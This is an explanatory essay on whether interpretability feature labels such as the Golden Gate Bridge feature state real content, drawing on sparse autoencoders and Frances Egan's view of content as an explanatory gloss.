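# Content as Explanatory Gloss and the Status of Interpretability Feature Labels

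## Features, labels and the question of what a feature represents

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how such a network produces its output by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers and name them. In the best-known case, from May 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that was strong where a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and called it the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

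The meaning of a feature's label is less clear than it looks. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. One of them, Frances Egan, holds that in theories of cognition, the description of what a state is about is a gloss that theorists add for their own purposes. Whether feature labels are also glosses depends on what a feature is and what a label for it could mean.

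### Activations as vectors

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each word or word fragment (a "token"). Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers specify a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Distances and directions still make sense in that space.

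The individual numbers, or neurons, turned out to be poor units to study because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more distinctions than it has neurons by giving each distinction its own direction. Under this hypothesis, the directions are nearly at right angles, so they interfere only a little. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the underlying assumption that concepts correspond to straight directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

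### The sparse autoencoder

If the interesting units are directions, somebody has to find them, and a space of thousands of dimensions contains a great many. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

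Here wᵢ is a list of weights as long as x, and bᵢ is a constant. The dot product wᵢ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. ReLU turns any negative number into zero. Suppose x is (3, 1) and the feature has weights (1, 0) and constant −2. The dot product is 3, and adding the constant gives 1, so the feature is active at strength 1. If x is (1, 4) instead, the result is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature is inactive.

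The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from these numbers:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector b is a fixed starting point and dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, so the reconstruction x̂ is the starting point plus so much of one direction plus so much of another. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large number of activation vectors:

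‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will trade for sparseness. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

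Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs of this kind on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, roughly 65 percent of which were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

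The SAE's training data are activation vectors, and its targets are the same vectors. No term in either equation or in the penalty refers to bridges or to anything else outside the network, and this omission matters for the philosophical question. Researchers could train an SAE without reading any of the text that produced the activations.

### Where labels come from

Researchers label a feature after finding it. In the most direct method, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls MaxAct, they run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. A person or another language model then reads the passages and describes what they seem to have in common. Templeton and colleagues took the examples they display from the top twenty passages. For feature number 31164353 in their largest SAE, the passages mention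 the Golden Gate Bridge.

Another method uses the model's output, comparing the feature's direction with the vectors for the words in the model's vocabulary and listing the words that the direction makes more likely. Shu and colleagues illustrate both methods on one feature. The words it favours include "food", "foods" and "products", and it is strongly active in a passage about how cooking alters the structure of starch. Most readers would label this feature "food", but the two methods need not agree, because one concerns the text that activates the feature and the other concerns the text that tends to follow. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat any description of a feature as a hypothesis about its behaviour that researchers can test.

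A labeller also needs a word for the concept. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no natural description. A labeller who came across such a concept in a list of top passages would presumably still write a label.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, but the word "feature" tends to obscure the difference. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content and has causal effects. The content is what that state represents. In his 2024 post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher of cognitive science, uses the example of a map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The two have quite different properties, since only the lines can smudge, for example.

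Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for a component inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This double usage goes back to the field's founding papers. In 2020 Chris Olah and his co-authors described features as things inside the network that weights connect, but also wrote of "dog related features" such as heads, which are parts of the dog.

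Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the public announcement of the bridge result, contains both uses a sentence apart. It first introduces features as "concepts that activate" when the model reads relevant text, then describes a specific combination of neurons that activates. Taken literally, this makes a feature both a concept and a combination of neurons.

Researchers still haven't settled what a feature is. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the direction a "feature vector". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), published the same month, uses "feature" for a unit in the SAE and treats its relation to human concepts as an open question. Barez and colleagues combine parts of both definitions. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept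 and causally bears on it. Under that definition, a direction that matches no concept isn't a feature.

Below, "feature" means the vehicle, a direction in a network's activations that an interpretability method picks out. Its content is what it represents, if it represents anything. Its label is the words that people or models attach to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) uses the term in a similar, purely geometric way. This usage has a clear advantage here because it leaves open whether a feature means anything, which a richer definition would settle in advance.

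Williams and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate pattern of activation a "representation". In that loose sense, every feature is trivially part of a representation. The dispute is about the stricter sense, in which a representation has the function of encoding something beyond itself.

### Accuracy and misrepresentation

Content in the stricter sense sets a standard of correctness. A belief that today is sunny is true if the day is sunny and false if it isn't. A belief that today is hot might have a different truth value in the same weather. A state's content determines its accuracy conditions, which are the circumstances under which the state is correct. When those conditions aren't met, the state misrepresents. Many philosophers think that something must be capable of misrepresenting to count as a genuine representation.

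Natural signs cannot misrepresent. Smoke means fire, and the rings of a tree stump mean years of growth, but if there was no fire, the smoke didn't mean fire. A thought that there is a fire can be false. A theory of content has to explain how a physical state goes from being a natural sign, like smoke, to having content that can be false, like a thought.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is an example. Templeton and colleagues observe that it is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. It might, for instance, be active on a passage about Alcatraz. If its content is that the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, the network has made a small mistake. If its content is that the text concerns a San Francisco landmark, the network is right and the label is wrong. If the feature has a statistical profile but no content, nobody has made a mistake about Alcatraz, and the label is at worst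 a loose summary. The activations are identical in all three cases.

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is a noun phrase, so it can be accurate or inaccurate only once it is expanded into a claim such as "this text concerns the bridge". Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, note that generic talk of features obscures whether a state represents an object, a property or a whole fact.

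Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what gives a state its content. According to causal theories, a state represents dogs because dogs cause it. According to informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about, which is roughly what it reliably occurs with. According to teleological theories, content depends on functions in the biologist's sense, usually the effects for which natural selection or learning preserved the state or the system that uses it.

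Error is hard for all of these theories to explain, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows. Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat, which poses the same problem as the passage about Alcatraz. If her state represents whatever causes it, then it represents a cat or a small fox, and she was right. Each theory needs a principled way to exclude small foxes from the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* records no agreement that any causal theory has done this without assuming the notion of meaning it is meant to explain.

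### Three readings of a label

So what does somebody assert who points at a direction and says "this is the Golden Gate Bridge feature"?

Researchers who call something a Golden Gate Bridge feature might be reporting a correlation. Their claim is then true if the feature is reliably more active on text about the bridge than on other text. According to Joshi and colleagues, this is about as much as the usual evidence supports. When a model writes a label that predicts the feature's activity on new passages, researchers tend to conclude that the feature corresponds to the named concept, but they have shown only that the label predicts the activity. A correlation has no accuracy conditions. It also doesn't single out the bridge, since a feature that correlates with the bridge will also correlate with the phrase "Golden Gate" and with tourism in San Francisco.

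They might instead be saying what the state means. On this semantic reading, the feature's content was the bridge before anyone looked, and a labeller can get it right or wrong. Content realism is the view that states have their contents independently of anyone's explanatory interests. Researchers' wording often suggests this view. In a single abstract, Templeton and colleagues write that features respond to concepts, correspond to famous places and represent deception, as if these were the same relation. Later they conclude from when another feature is active that it "represents" a broad variety of errors in code, and only then test whether it affects the model's behaviour.

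The remaining possibility is that the label is a convenient description. "Golden Gate Bridge" is easier to remember than 31164353, and it helps people guess what the feature will do. On this instrumental reading, a label can be judged only by how well it serves a purpose, because there is no further fact about meaning for it to match. Joshi and colleagues write that when a feature is labeled "deception", the model may genuinely represent deception, or researchers may have made up a useful fiction. They connect the second option with constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory has to fit what people can observe but need not be true of what they can't. Barez and colleagues list "Interpretation vs. Truth" among the field's open problems.

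Experiments on the model do not obviously decide between these readings. Steering means raising or lowering a feature's activation and observing how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. A defender of the correlational reading can count this as another regularity, a content realist can take it as an effect of the feature's content, and an instrumentalist can take it as a sign that the label is useful. The choice of reading hardly matters for a bridge, but it might for "deception", because someone who mistakes a report of a correlation for a statement of meaning may infer too much about what a model is doing. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

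The instrumental reading concerns what features represent, and it is compatible with the features themselves being real. Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They stayed agnostic, though they took the recurrence of similar features across different models as a hint that features exist beyond any one model. Their question is about vehicles, the internal states that carry content. Someone could firmly believe that models are composed of features, hold that a feature's direction is a real working part of the network, and still regard the label "Golden Gate Bridge" as a convenience. Egan gives a similar account of cognitive theories, in which the internal states are real and causally effective, while what they are about belongs to the gloss.

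## Egan's distinction between a computational theory and its gloss

Frances Egan has taught philosophy at Rutgers University since 1990, and much of her work is about what representational content does in computational theories of the mind. Her fullest account is *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), which presents her 2021 Paris lectures. Most of her examples come from the science of vision and movement, but the simplest is a machine that adds.

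### The adder

An adding machine works by physical states causing other physical states, without any understanding of numbers, so something has to explain why those changes of state amount to addition. Egan does this in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020) with two mappings. A realization function groups the machine's physical states into the types that matter for its operation, called vehicles. An interpretation function then pairs each vehicle with a number.

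Suppose the machine is electronic and somebody uses it to add 2 and 3. With some invented voltages, the sum looks like this:

| | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Vehicles | A and B | C |
| Physical states | 0.41 volts and 0.59 volts | 1.02 volts |

The realization function maps the bottom row to the middle one. It groups voltages from 0.3 to 0.5 volts as state A, from 0.5 to 0.7 as state B, and from 0.9 to 1.1 as state C, because differences within each range do not affect what the machine does next. The interpretation function maps the middle row to the top one, pairing A with 2, B with 3 and C with 5. The inputs cause the output in the lower two rows, but in the top row 5 is the sum of 2 and 3, which is not a causal relation.

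For the machine to be an adder, whenever it is in the states paired with any numbers n and m, those states must cause the state paired with n + m. One correct answer isn't enough, since a machine stuck in state C would also get 2 + 3 right. Any real machine runs out of states for very large numbers, so this description is slightly idealised.

Egan calls the numbers the machine's mathematical content. On her view, to describe a mechanism as computing a function just is to treat its inputs as standing for the function's arguments and its outputs as standing for the values. Nobody has to find a further connection between a voltage and the number 5. (Some philosophers, including Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, doubt that this settles which function a mechanism computes.)

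Egan is a realist about the vehicles. She compares them to genes. Molecular biologists group chemical structures by their power to produce proteins and ignore some of their other chemical properties, and nobody concludes that genes are unreal. The realization function likewise groups neural states and ignores some of their other properties. The vehicles don't have to be anything like symbols or sentences. Egan writes that a pattern of activation in an artificial neural network can be a vehicle if it has a causal role in the capacity that a theorist wants to explain and the theorist assigns it a content.

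### Marr's filter

The neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision* contains Egan's favourite example. Marr described an early stage of visual processing that takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and applies a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian part blurs the image, replacing each intensity with a weighted average of the intensities around it, which removes noise. The Laplacian part adds together the second derivatives of the blurred image in the horizontal and vertical directions. If I is the image, G is the Gaussian and ∗ stands for the blurring operation, the output is:

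∂²(G ∗ I)/∂x² + ∂²(G ∗ I)/∂y²

A single row of points shows why anybody would want this. Suppose the blurred intensities are 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. The steps between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and the changes in those steps are 2, 4, −4, −2. The sign flips from plus to minus exactly where the intensity climbs fastest, between 12 and 18. Marr called such a point a zero-crossing. (Egan usually describes the filter's output as the rate of intensity change. Strictly, a second derivative measures how that rate is itself changing, which is why the zeros are the interesting places.)

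Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, calls this kind of purely mathematical description a function-theoretic characterization and stresses how little it assumes. The filter would compute the same function in an auditory system, in a brain in a vat, or on a planet where light behaved differently. The characterization also places the filter in a class of devices that mathematicians already understand well.

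To explain why the filter helps anyone see, the theorist needs facts about the environment as well as the mathematics. Egan calls these facts the ecological component. In our environment, sharp changes in intensity that appear together at several scales of blurring usually correspond to a physical change, such as one in depth, surface orientation, reflectance or lighting. If they didn't, the filter would run just as well but be useless for seeing.

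The cognitive content is "edge". Marr named the structure that this processing produces EDGE. Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, points out that Marr could instead have named it after its shape, as he did with BLOB and BAR, or called it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17". The function, the neural hardware and the correlations with the scene would have been the same. The name EDGE draws attention to the structure's role in the longer process by which a person comes to see how a scene is laid out.

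### Reaching for an object

Her other main example comes from a 2005 book on motor control by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. A person sits at a table, looking straight ahead, and reaches for an object. Shadmehr and Wise divide the task into three computations:

1. From the angles of the joints, compute where the hand is, in coordinates centred on the eyes.
2. Subtract the hand's position from the target's position.
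3. From that difference, compute how the joint angles have to change.

The middle step is vector subtraction. If the hand is at (10, 20) and the target is at (25, 28), the difference is (15, 8), so the hand has to move 15 units across and 8 units forward. The brain repeats the calculation as the arm moves, until the difference is zero.

The same subtraction can serve tasks other than reaching. Egan imagines a sailor who knows the distance and bearing from his home port to his ship, and from the port to some buried treasure. He can use the subtraction to find his course to the treasure. It counts as a way of reaching for things because of the ecological component, which here would include the fact that the input states normally vary with the actual positions of the hand and the object. Someone who had just put on prism goggles, which shift the visual scene to one side, would subtract correctly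 and still miss. The cognitive contents are the position of the hand, the position of the object and the change in the elbow's angle, which are the contents a textbook would mention.

### What belongs to the theory

Egan uses "theory proper" for everything in these examples except the cognitive contents. Egan's 2018 chapter lists five elements: the mathematical function, the algorithms for computing it, the structures that the algorithms maintain, the processes that operate on those structures, and the ecological component. The first four describe the mechanism in any environment, so they also predict its behavior where it would not help the organism. Theorists need the ecological component to explain why the mechanism succeeds in its actual environment.

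Egan holds that these five elements are, strictly speaking, enough to explain a creature's success at seeing or reaching and its occasional failures. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, however, defends a larger explanatory role for content. The cognitive contents form what Egan calls the intentional gloss. Philosophers use "intentional" to mean being about something, and by "gloss" she means only an informal characterization.

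One could reasonably ask whether the ecological component is just content under another name. If the theory already includes the fact that a structure correlates with edges, the gloss seems to have nothing left to add. The philosopher Pierre Jacob raised a version of this worry when he introduced Egan's lectures, asking whether her view allows her to put the ecological component in the theory rather than in the gloss. His remarks appear on the Institut Jean Nicod's *Conférences et Prix Jean-Nicod 2021* page.

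Egan's answer is clearest in a later exchange with two critics, *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, where she writes that the conditions a structure correlates with are "objective determinants of content, not content itself". Suppose an edge triggers the structure 95 percent of the time and a shadow triggers it the rest of the time. The theory includes those figures, but they don't make the responses to shadows errors, because the structure also correlates with "edge or shadow". Adding that the structure represents edges makes the other 5 percent errors, and Egan assigns that step to the gloss.

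Egan's other reason for separating a theory from its gloss doesn't depend on any puzzle about meaning. Theorists want their theories to hold in every environment, including those where a particular gloss would make no sense. The description of Marr's filter still applies on the planet with strange light, where the gloss "edge" might not.

### The three claims

Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (January 2026) reduces the account to three claims:

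1. Treating a state as a representation doesn't presuppose a special, substantive relation between the state and what it is about.
2. Content isn't an essential property of mental states. The very same kind of state could have had a different content, or no content at all.
3. People always attribute content for pragmatic reasons. The attribution characterises, for certain purposes, features of the mind that are not themselves intentional.

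Egan denies that any one relation between a brain state and the world is the relation that fixes the state's content. She accepts that a brain state can stand in many relations to the world. Things cause it, it correlates with things, and groups of states may share a structure with things, as a map does with a territory. Her usual example is a frog whose internal state correlates equally well with flies, food and small dark moving things.

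Whether content is essential to a state depends on how a science sorts its states. If vision scientists sorted states by what they represent, a state with different content would be a different kind of state. Egan thinks they sort by role in processing, so Marr's filter would be the same mechanism with a different content if it were moved into the auditory system. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that this begs the question, because a realist about content would dispute that the states in the two systems are of the same kind.

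The second claim also needs a qualification. It is best read as a claim about cognitive content, because it fits poorly with what Egan says about mathematical content. In her earlier papers, mathematical content is essential, in that a mechanism that computed a different function would be a different computational mechanism. But it was never essential in a way that would support realism about that content. Even in 2013 she thought that theorists describe mechanisms by familiar functions partly because they already know how such functions work, and in the précis she sees little point in asking whether the structures "really represent specific vectors".

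### What a gloss is for

Egan thinks it is useful for scientists to write about representations of edges even if the theory proper can explain everything by itself. The most important purpose of a gloss is to link the theory to the capacity it is meant to explain. Research on vision starts from an everyday description of what people can do, such as seeing what is where, and ends with filters, derivatives and correlations. A student who read only the mathematics might reasonably ask how it relates to seeing. Egan calls cognitive content the "connective tissue" between the mathematics and the everyday description.

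Egan expects this gap wherever a science explains something familiar in unfamiliar terms. Biochemists, for example, explained life through the chemistry of carbon molecules, without the vital force that people had believed in. In a 2018 manuscript of *Deflationary Account*, she adds that the gap would remain even if philosophers found the physical conditions that fix content, because those conditions would probably be so complicated that someone would still have to explain what they had to do with meaning.

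In the comments on Egan's précis, a reader argued that if scientists start from a capacity they describe in terms of knowing and seeing, then intentional description comes first and isn't an optional layer on top of a neutral mechanism. Egan agreed about the starting point but rejected the conclusion, because what scientists want to explain can be intentional even if the explanation isn't. Her reply seems logically right, but it doesn't by itself show that any actual explanation of vision manages without content, which depends on the details of the theories.

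A gloss also picks out one part of a long causal chain. When an animal sees a cat, light reflected from the cat forms a pattern on the retina, which sets off a series of neural events. Any of these could be what a later state is about. Theorists usually choose the cat, because they want to explain how the animal copes with its surroundings. Egan thinks this is why content can look like a cause. A good gloss picks out an important part of the causal story, but the vehicles do all the causing.

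Deeper inside a mechanism, a theorist may assign content only to keep track of the processing. The structure EDGE can respond to a change in depth, orientation, lighting or reflectance. Because that list is unwieldy, a theorist describing an early stage of processing may prefer to say that zero-crossings represent discontinuities in the image. This content is closer to the retina and less interesting to someone who wants to know how people get around, but it helps a student follow the process.

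Researchers sometimes attribute content long before they have a theory to gloss. They may describe a capacity as getting "shape from shading", or suppose that some cells in the visual cortex represent edges, without knowing which structures are involved or what those structures compute. The content is then a placeholder for the missing theory and helps researchers decide where to look. Once they have found the cells and measured what they respond to, they can revise the description.

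The philosopher William Bechtel thinks this understates what scientists are doing. His example is the discovery in the 1970s of place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular location. He argues that much of the later research aimed to find out what these cells represent. Egan replies that the achievement was to discover which conditions make the cells fire and how the firing guides the rat's behaviour. Once that is known, she thinks, saying that a cell "represents this location" adds nothing of theoretical significance. She and Bechtel agree about the experiments and about how useful it was to attribute representations to the cells during the research, but they disagree about whether the finished theory still contains those attributions.

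### Accurate runs and mistakes

Finally, theorists use content to sort a mechanism's runs into accurate and mistaken ones. In poor light, a shadow can trigger the structure EDGE. The filter is still working properly when this happens. It computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, as it always does, and the shadow produces the same sharp change in intensity as the border of an object. But the visual system has failed at the larger task of seeing what is where. Relative to that task, and to the content "edge" that theorists assign because of it, the mechanism has misrepresented the shadow as an edge.

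Egan's other example is an Ames room, a distorted room built to look rectangular from one viewing point. People who look into it misjudge its shape although their visual systems are working normally. Egan says that if someone's normal environment were like that, so that the structures in their visual system never helped them see, theorists might assign those structures no cognitive content at all. The mechanism would still compute its function, but it would not misrepresent anything.

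A mechanism can also make a mathematical error. If the system that subtracts vectors overheated and produced (15, 3) instead of (15, 8), it would misrepresent the difference. This error is relative to the mathematical function, not the capacity, so a theorist could describe it without mentioning hands or cups.

Egan makes room for misrepresentation more easily than causal and informational theories do, but a realist will think that she gives up a great deal to do so. On her account, whether a mechanism has made a mistake about an edge depends not only on the mechanism and its environment but also on a description that somebody had reasons to adopt.

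### Why a gloss can still be wrong

Egan argues that theorists cannot assign just any content to a system's states. Suppose someone proposed that the states represent the Dow Jones index. The proposal would be justified only if the states tracked the market's rises and falls, which, barring a miracle, would require a causal connection between the states and share prices. A theorist who found no such connection would have to give up the gloss, however convenient it was.

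Tracking isn't enough either, because the theorist also has to explain how the system's use of the states contributes to the capacity in question. By this standard, a theory of vision should not assign the content "edge" to a structure that varied with edges but had no effect on anything the animal did.

So empirical facts rule out most candidate contents, and the theorist chooses among the rest according to explanatory interests. The amount of choice varies from case to case. If a state tracked only one thing that mattered to the capacity, the theorist would have very little choice. Egan's view therefore depends on the facts usually leaving several candidates.

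### Content and measurement

In the book, Egan compares content to the numbers on a measuring scale. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we make a claim about the room that a thermometer can check. But the room doesn't contain the number 20 or stand in some special relation to it. We use the number to pick out a physical state by its place on a scale, and not everything true of the number is true of the temperature. Twenty is twice ten, but a room at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C. On the Fahrenheit scale, the same rooms are at 68 and 50.

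According to Orlandi, Egan uses this comparison both for mathematical content and for everyday talk about beliefs. When people say that somebody believes it is raining, they use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes behind that person's behaviour, and those causes needn't have a grammar as the sentence does. Different contents can pick out the same causes. The *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* quotes a passage in which Egan considers two physically identical people, one on Earth and one on a planet whose rivers contain a different chemical instead of water. Philosophers often say that their thoughts are about different substances. Egan compares the two contents to 212 and 100, which pick out the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius.

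The review replies that the analogy fails because 212 and 100 denote the same temperature, whereas the two thoughts are about different substances. This seems to compare the wrong things. In Egan's analogy, the contents correspond to the numbers, which differ, and the temperature corresponds to the inner causes, which are the same in both people. The objection works only for someone who already holds that different surroundings make the mental state itself different.

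Orlandi's doubt is harder to answer, because the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary in a way that the choice of a content doesn't seem to be, and it's unclear what would correspond to changing scales. Converting 212°F to 100°C never makes a correct reading incorrect. But in the case of Marr's filter, if a theorist changes the content of a structure from "edge" to "discontinuity in the image", its response to a shadow changes from a mistake into an accurate report. The two glosses set different conditions for accuracy, so they aren't equivalent in the way the two temperatures are. Egan can accept this, since she holds that accuracy exists only relative to a gloss. The thermometer shows how a description can be objective without being literal, but not how a choice of description could create the possibility of error.

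### Fictionalism, Dennett and Chomsky

Egan's view differs from fictionalism, though neither takes content at face value. Fictionalists hold that talk of mental representations is a useful fiction, and Orlandi compares such talk to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets. Egan objects that fictional things can't cause anything, while representations are supposed to have effects. She counts the vehicles as real, so on her view the representations that cause behaviour are real too.

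That answers someone who thinks the representations are fictions, but not a fictionalist who accepts the vehicles and says that only their contents are made up. Egan's best reply to this fictionalist is probably in the 2018 chapter, where she describes "represents edges" as shorthand for the facts in the ecological component. Shorthand for real correlations isn't a fiction. Still, the correlations don't include accuracy conditions, so on accuracy conditions she and this fictionalist are close.

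According to Daniel Dennett's interpretivism, very roughly, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs. The system doesn't need a separate inner state for each belief. Egan's theorist, by contrast, has to find inner structures and say what they cause. Egan insists that these structures have their causal roles whatever anybody says about them, and that only their contents depend on interpretation. She would not say that a theory posits representations just because it successfully predicts a system's behavior from the outside.

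Of the three, Noam Chomsky is the closest to Egan. He argues that when Marr writes about "representations", he doesn't mean representations of anything, and that questions about their content have no answer. He assigns concepts such as error and misrepresentation to an informal presentation "intended for general motivation". Egan illustrates his position with the adder, where he removes the top row and leaves vehicles that stand for nothing. She agrees with him that cognitive content is not part of the theory proper. Jacob reasonably asked how far the two disagree.

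Part of Egan's answer is that the theory does treat the structures as representing something, namely numbers and vectors. This difference looks smaller if mathematical content is itself only a convenient way to describe what causes what. Her other argument is stronger. Chomsky wants to keep the view that theories of language and vision are theories of a competence, which a person can exercise well or badly, so the idea of getting things right is present before the theory begins. Egan argues that a theorist who refuses to connect the mechanism with edges or noun phrases cannot show that it is the mechanism behind that competence.

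## The argument that causal and informational facts do not fix content

Egan keeps cognitive content out of the theory proper largely because the facts about a mechanism and its surroundings seem to leave several candidates for what a state represents. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem. Many of them treat it as a difficulty that a better theory of content will remove, but she takes it as evidence about what content is. Her argument has four steps:

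1. If a state really has a content, whatever anyone's interests are, that content must be determinate.
2. The natural relations that might fix the content (causal, informational, teleological and structural) each leave several candidates.
3. Theorists who ascribe a single content choose it from these candidates according to what they want to explain.
4. So the content that theorists ascribe depends partly on their interests.

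The conclusion is only about what theorists ascribe, and it would follow even without the demand that content be determinate. That demand matters for the stronger conclusion that the state had no content before the theorists chose one. If real content has to be determinate, and nothing in nature determines it, then the state has no real content for a content realist to identify.

The demand arises because we can't tell whether a state has misrepresented anything without settling which content it has, as with Joan's fox.

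The relations have to be natural, in that a theorist can describe them without mentioning meaning or what would make a good explanation. Otherwise the theorist would be assuming what the theory was meant to explain.

### What each relation leaves open

Anyone who thinks states represent their causes has to explain why a state represents a dog and not the pattern of light the dog produces on the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a proposal to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. This excludes drugs, electrodes and bad light, but it doesn't exclude the retinal pattern, because even in the best light a dog affects the brain only through the retina. If dogs are the only things that cause the state in good light, its content could also equally be "dog in good light" or "dog".

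Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, who developed the best-known informational theories, added further conditions. Dretske counted only what triggers the state during a period of learning. Fodor's condition deals with cases such as when a large rat on a dark night triggers a state that means "cat". He proposed, roughly, that rats trigger the state only because cats do, whereas cats would trigger it even if rats didn't. Egan thinks that even Fodor's conditions, which are the most elaborate, do not rule out rival contents.

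Structural theories start from the way a map matches its territory. Suppose a mechanism has three states, ordered by how strongly some neurons fire. That order might match the order of three objects by distance, but it might equally match their order by weight or age. The match alone doesn't determine which of these the states represent. A territory also resembles its map as much as the map resembles it, so resemblance alone doesn't determine which one represents the other. A structural theorist therefore has to add something about how the system uses its states.

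Teleological theories, which are usually tested on the example of a frog, look more promising because they distinguish what a state is for from whatever happens to trigger it.

### The frog

A frog shoots out its tongue at almost any small dark thing that moves through its field of view, usually a fly but sometimes a pellet from a BB gun. Some state in its visual system links what it sees to the snap, and natural selection presumably preserved that state because it helped frogs eat. The state's function could be to indicate flies, frog food or small dark moving things. *Content is pragmatic* (Egan, 2020) cites Kim Sterelny, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, respectively, for these three views.

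The three contents disagree about which snaps are mistakes:

| The frog snaps at | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary fly | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| a small, dark, edible moth | mistaken | accurate | accurate |
| a poisonous fly | accurate | mistaken | accurate |
| a pellet | mistaken | mistaken | accurate |

The history of natural selection doesn't show which column is right. Following Neander, Bergman says in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (2021) that the frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. All three are part of the full explanation of why the state survived.

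In the comments on her précis, Egan matches each content to a question. A theorist explaining the frog's role in its environmental niche may choose "fly". One explaining how the process contributes to the frog's survival and well-being may choose "frog food". For someone who wants to know how the prey-catching mechanism works, "small dark moving thing" is the natural choice, because the mechanism responds to those properties. Once a theorist has chosen, the table shows which snaps count as mistakes.

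Ordinary language also influences which content theorists assign. Wherever there is a fly, there is also an undetached part of a fly and a brief stage in the fly's history, the kind of example the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. The frog would eat just as well if the state indicated fly parts or fly stages. Egan thinks theorists prefer "fly" because public language already classifies things as flies, not because of anything they have found in the frog.

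### Visua and Twin Visua

The frog's surroundings stay the same, and only the theorist's question changes. In another case, which Egan adapted from the philosopher Gabriel Segal, the surroundings change too.

Visua is an imaginary mechanism that calculates the distance to objects by comparing the slightly different positions of points in the two eyes' retinal images. Its states vary with edges in the nearby environment, and theorists informally describe it as representing edges.

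Twin Visua is a physical duplicate of Visua on another planet, Twin Earth. It computes the same mathematical functions, using the same algorithms and neural hardware. But light behaves differently on Twin Earth, so Twin Visua's states vary with shadows rather than with the boundaries of objects. Tracking shadows happens to help the creatures there see what is where, so Twin Visua is a visual mechanism too.

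An editor at MIT Press asks the author of a popular textbook on Visua for a new edition that will sell on both Earth and Twin Earth. The author can keep the account of the computation but has to change the account of what the mechanism represents, because the mechanism tracks edges on Earth and shadows on Twin Earth. The author therefore invents a more general property covering both, the "edgedow", and writes that the mechanism represents edgedows.

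Sales on Earth fall sharply because readers have to learn a new word and then consult an appendix for their own planet to find out how detecting edgedows helps anyone to see. The editor had hoped to follow this book with an intergalactic edition that would specify what the mechanism represents in any environment. She drops the plan and commissions a separate interpretation for each planet, to accompany the same account of the mechanism.

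"Edgedow" would not be general enough for a computational theory written for every possible environment, because on a third planet the same states might vary with something else. Egan concludes that such a theory probably wouldn't assign anything resembling ordinary content.

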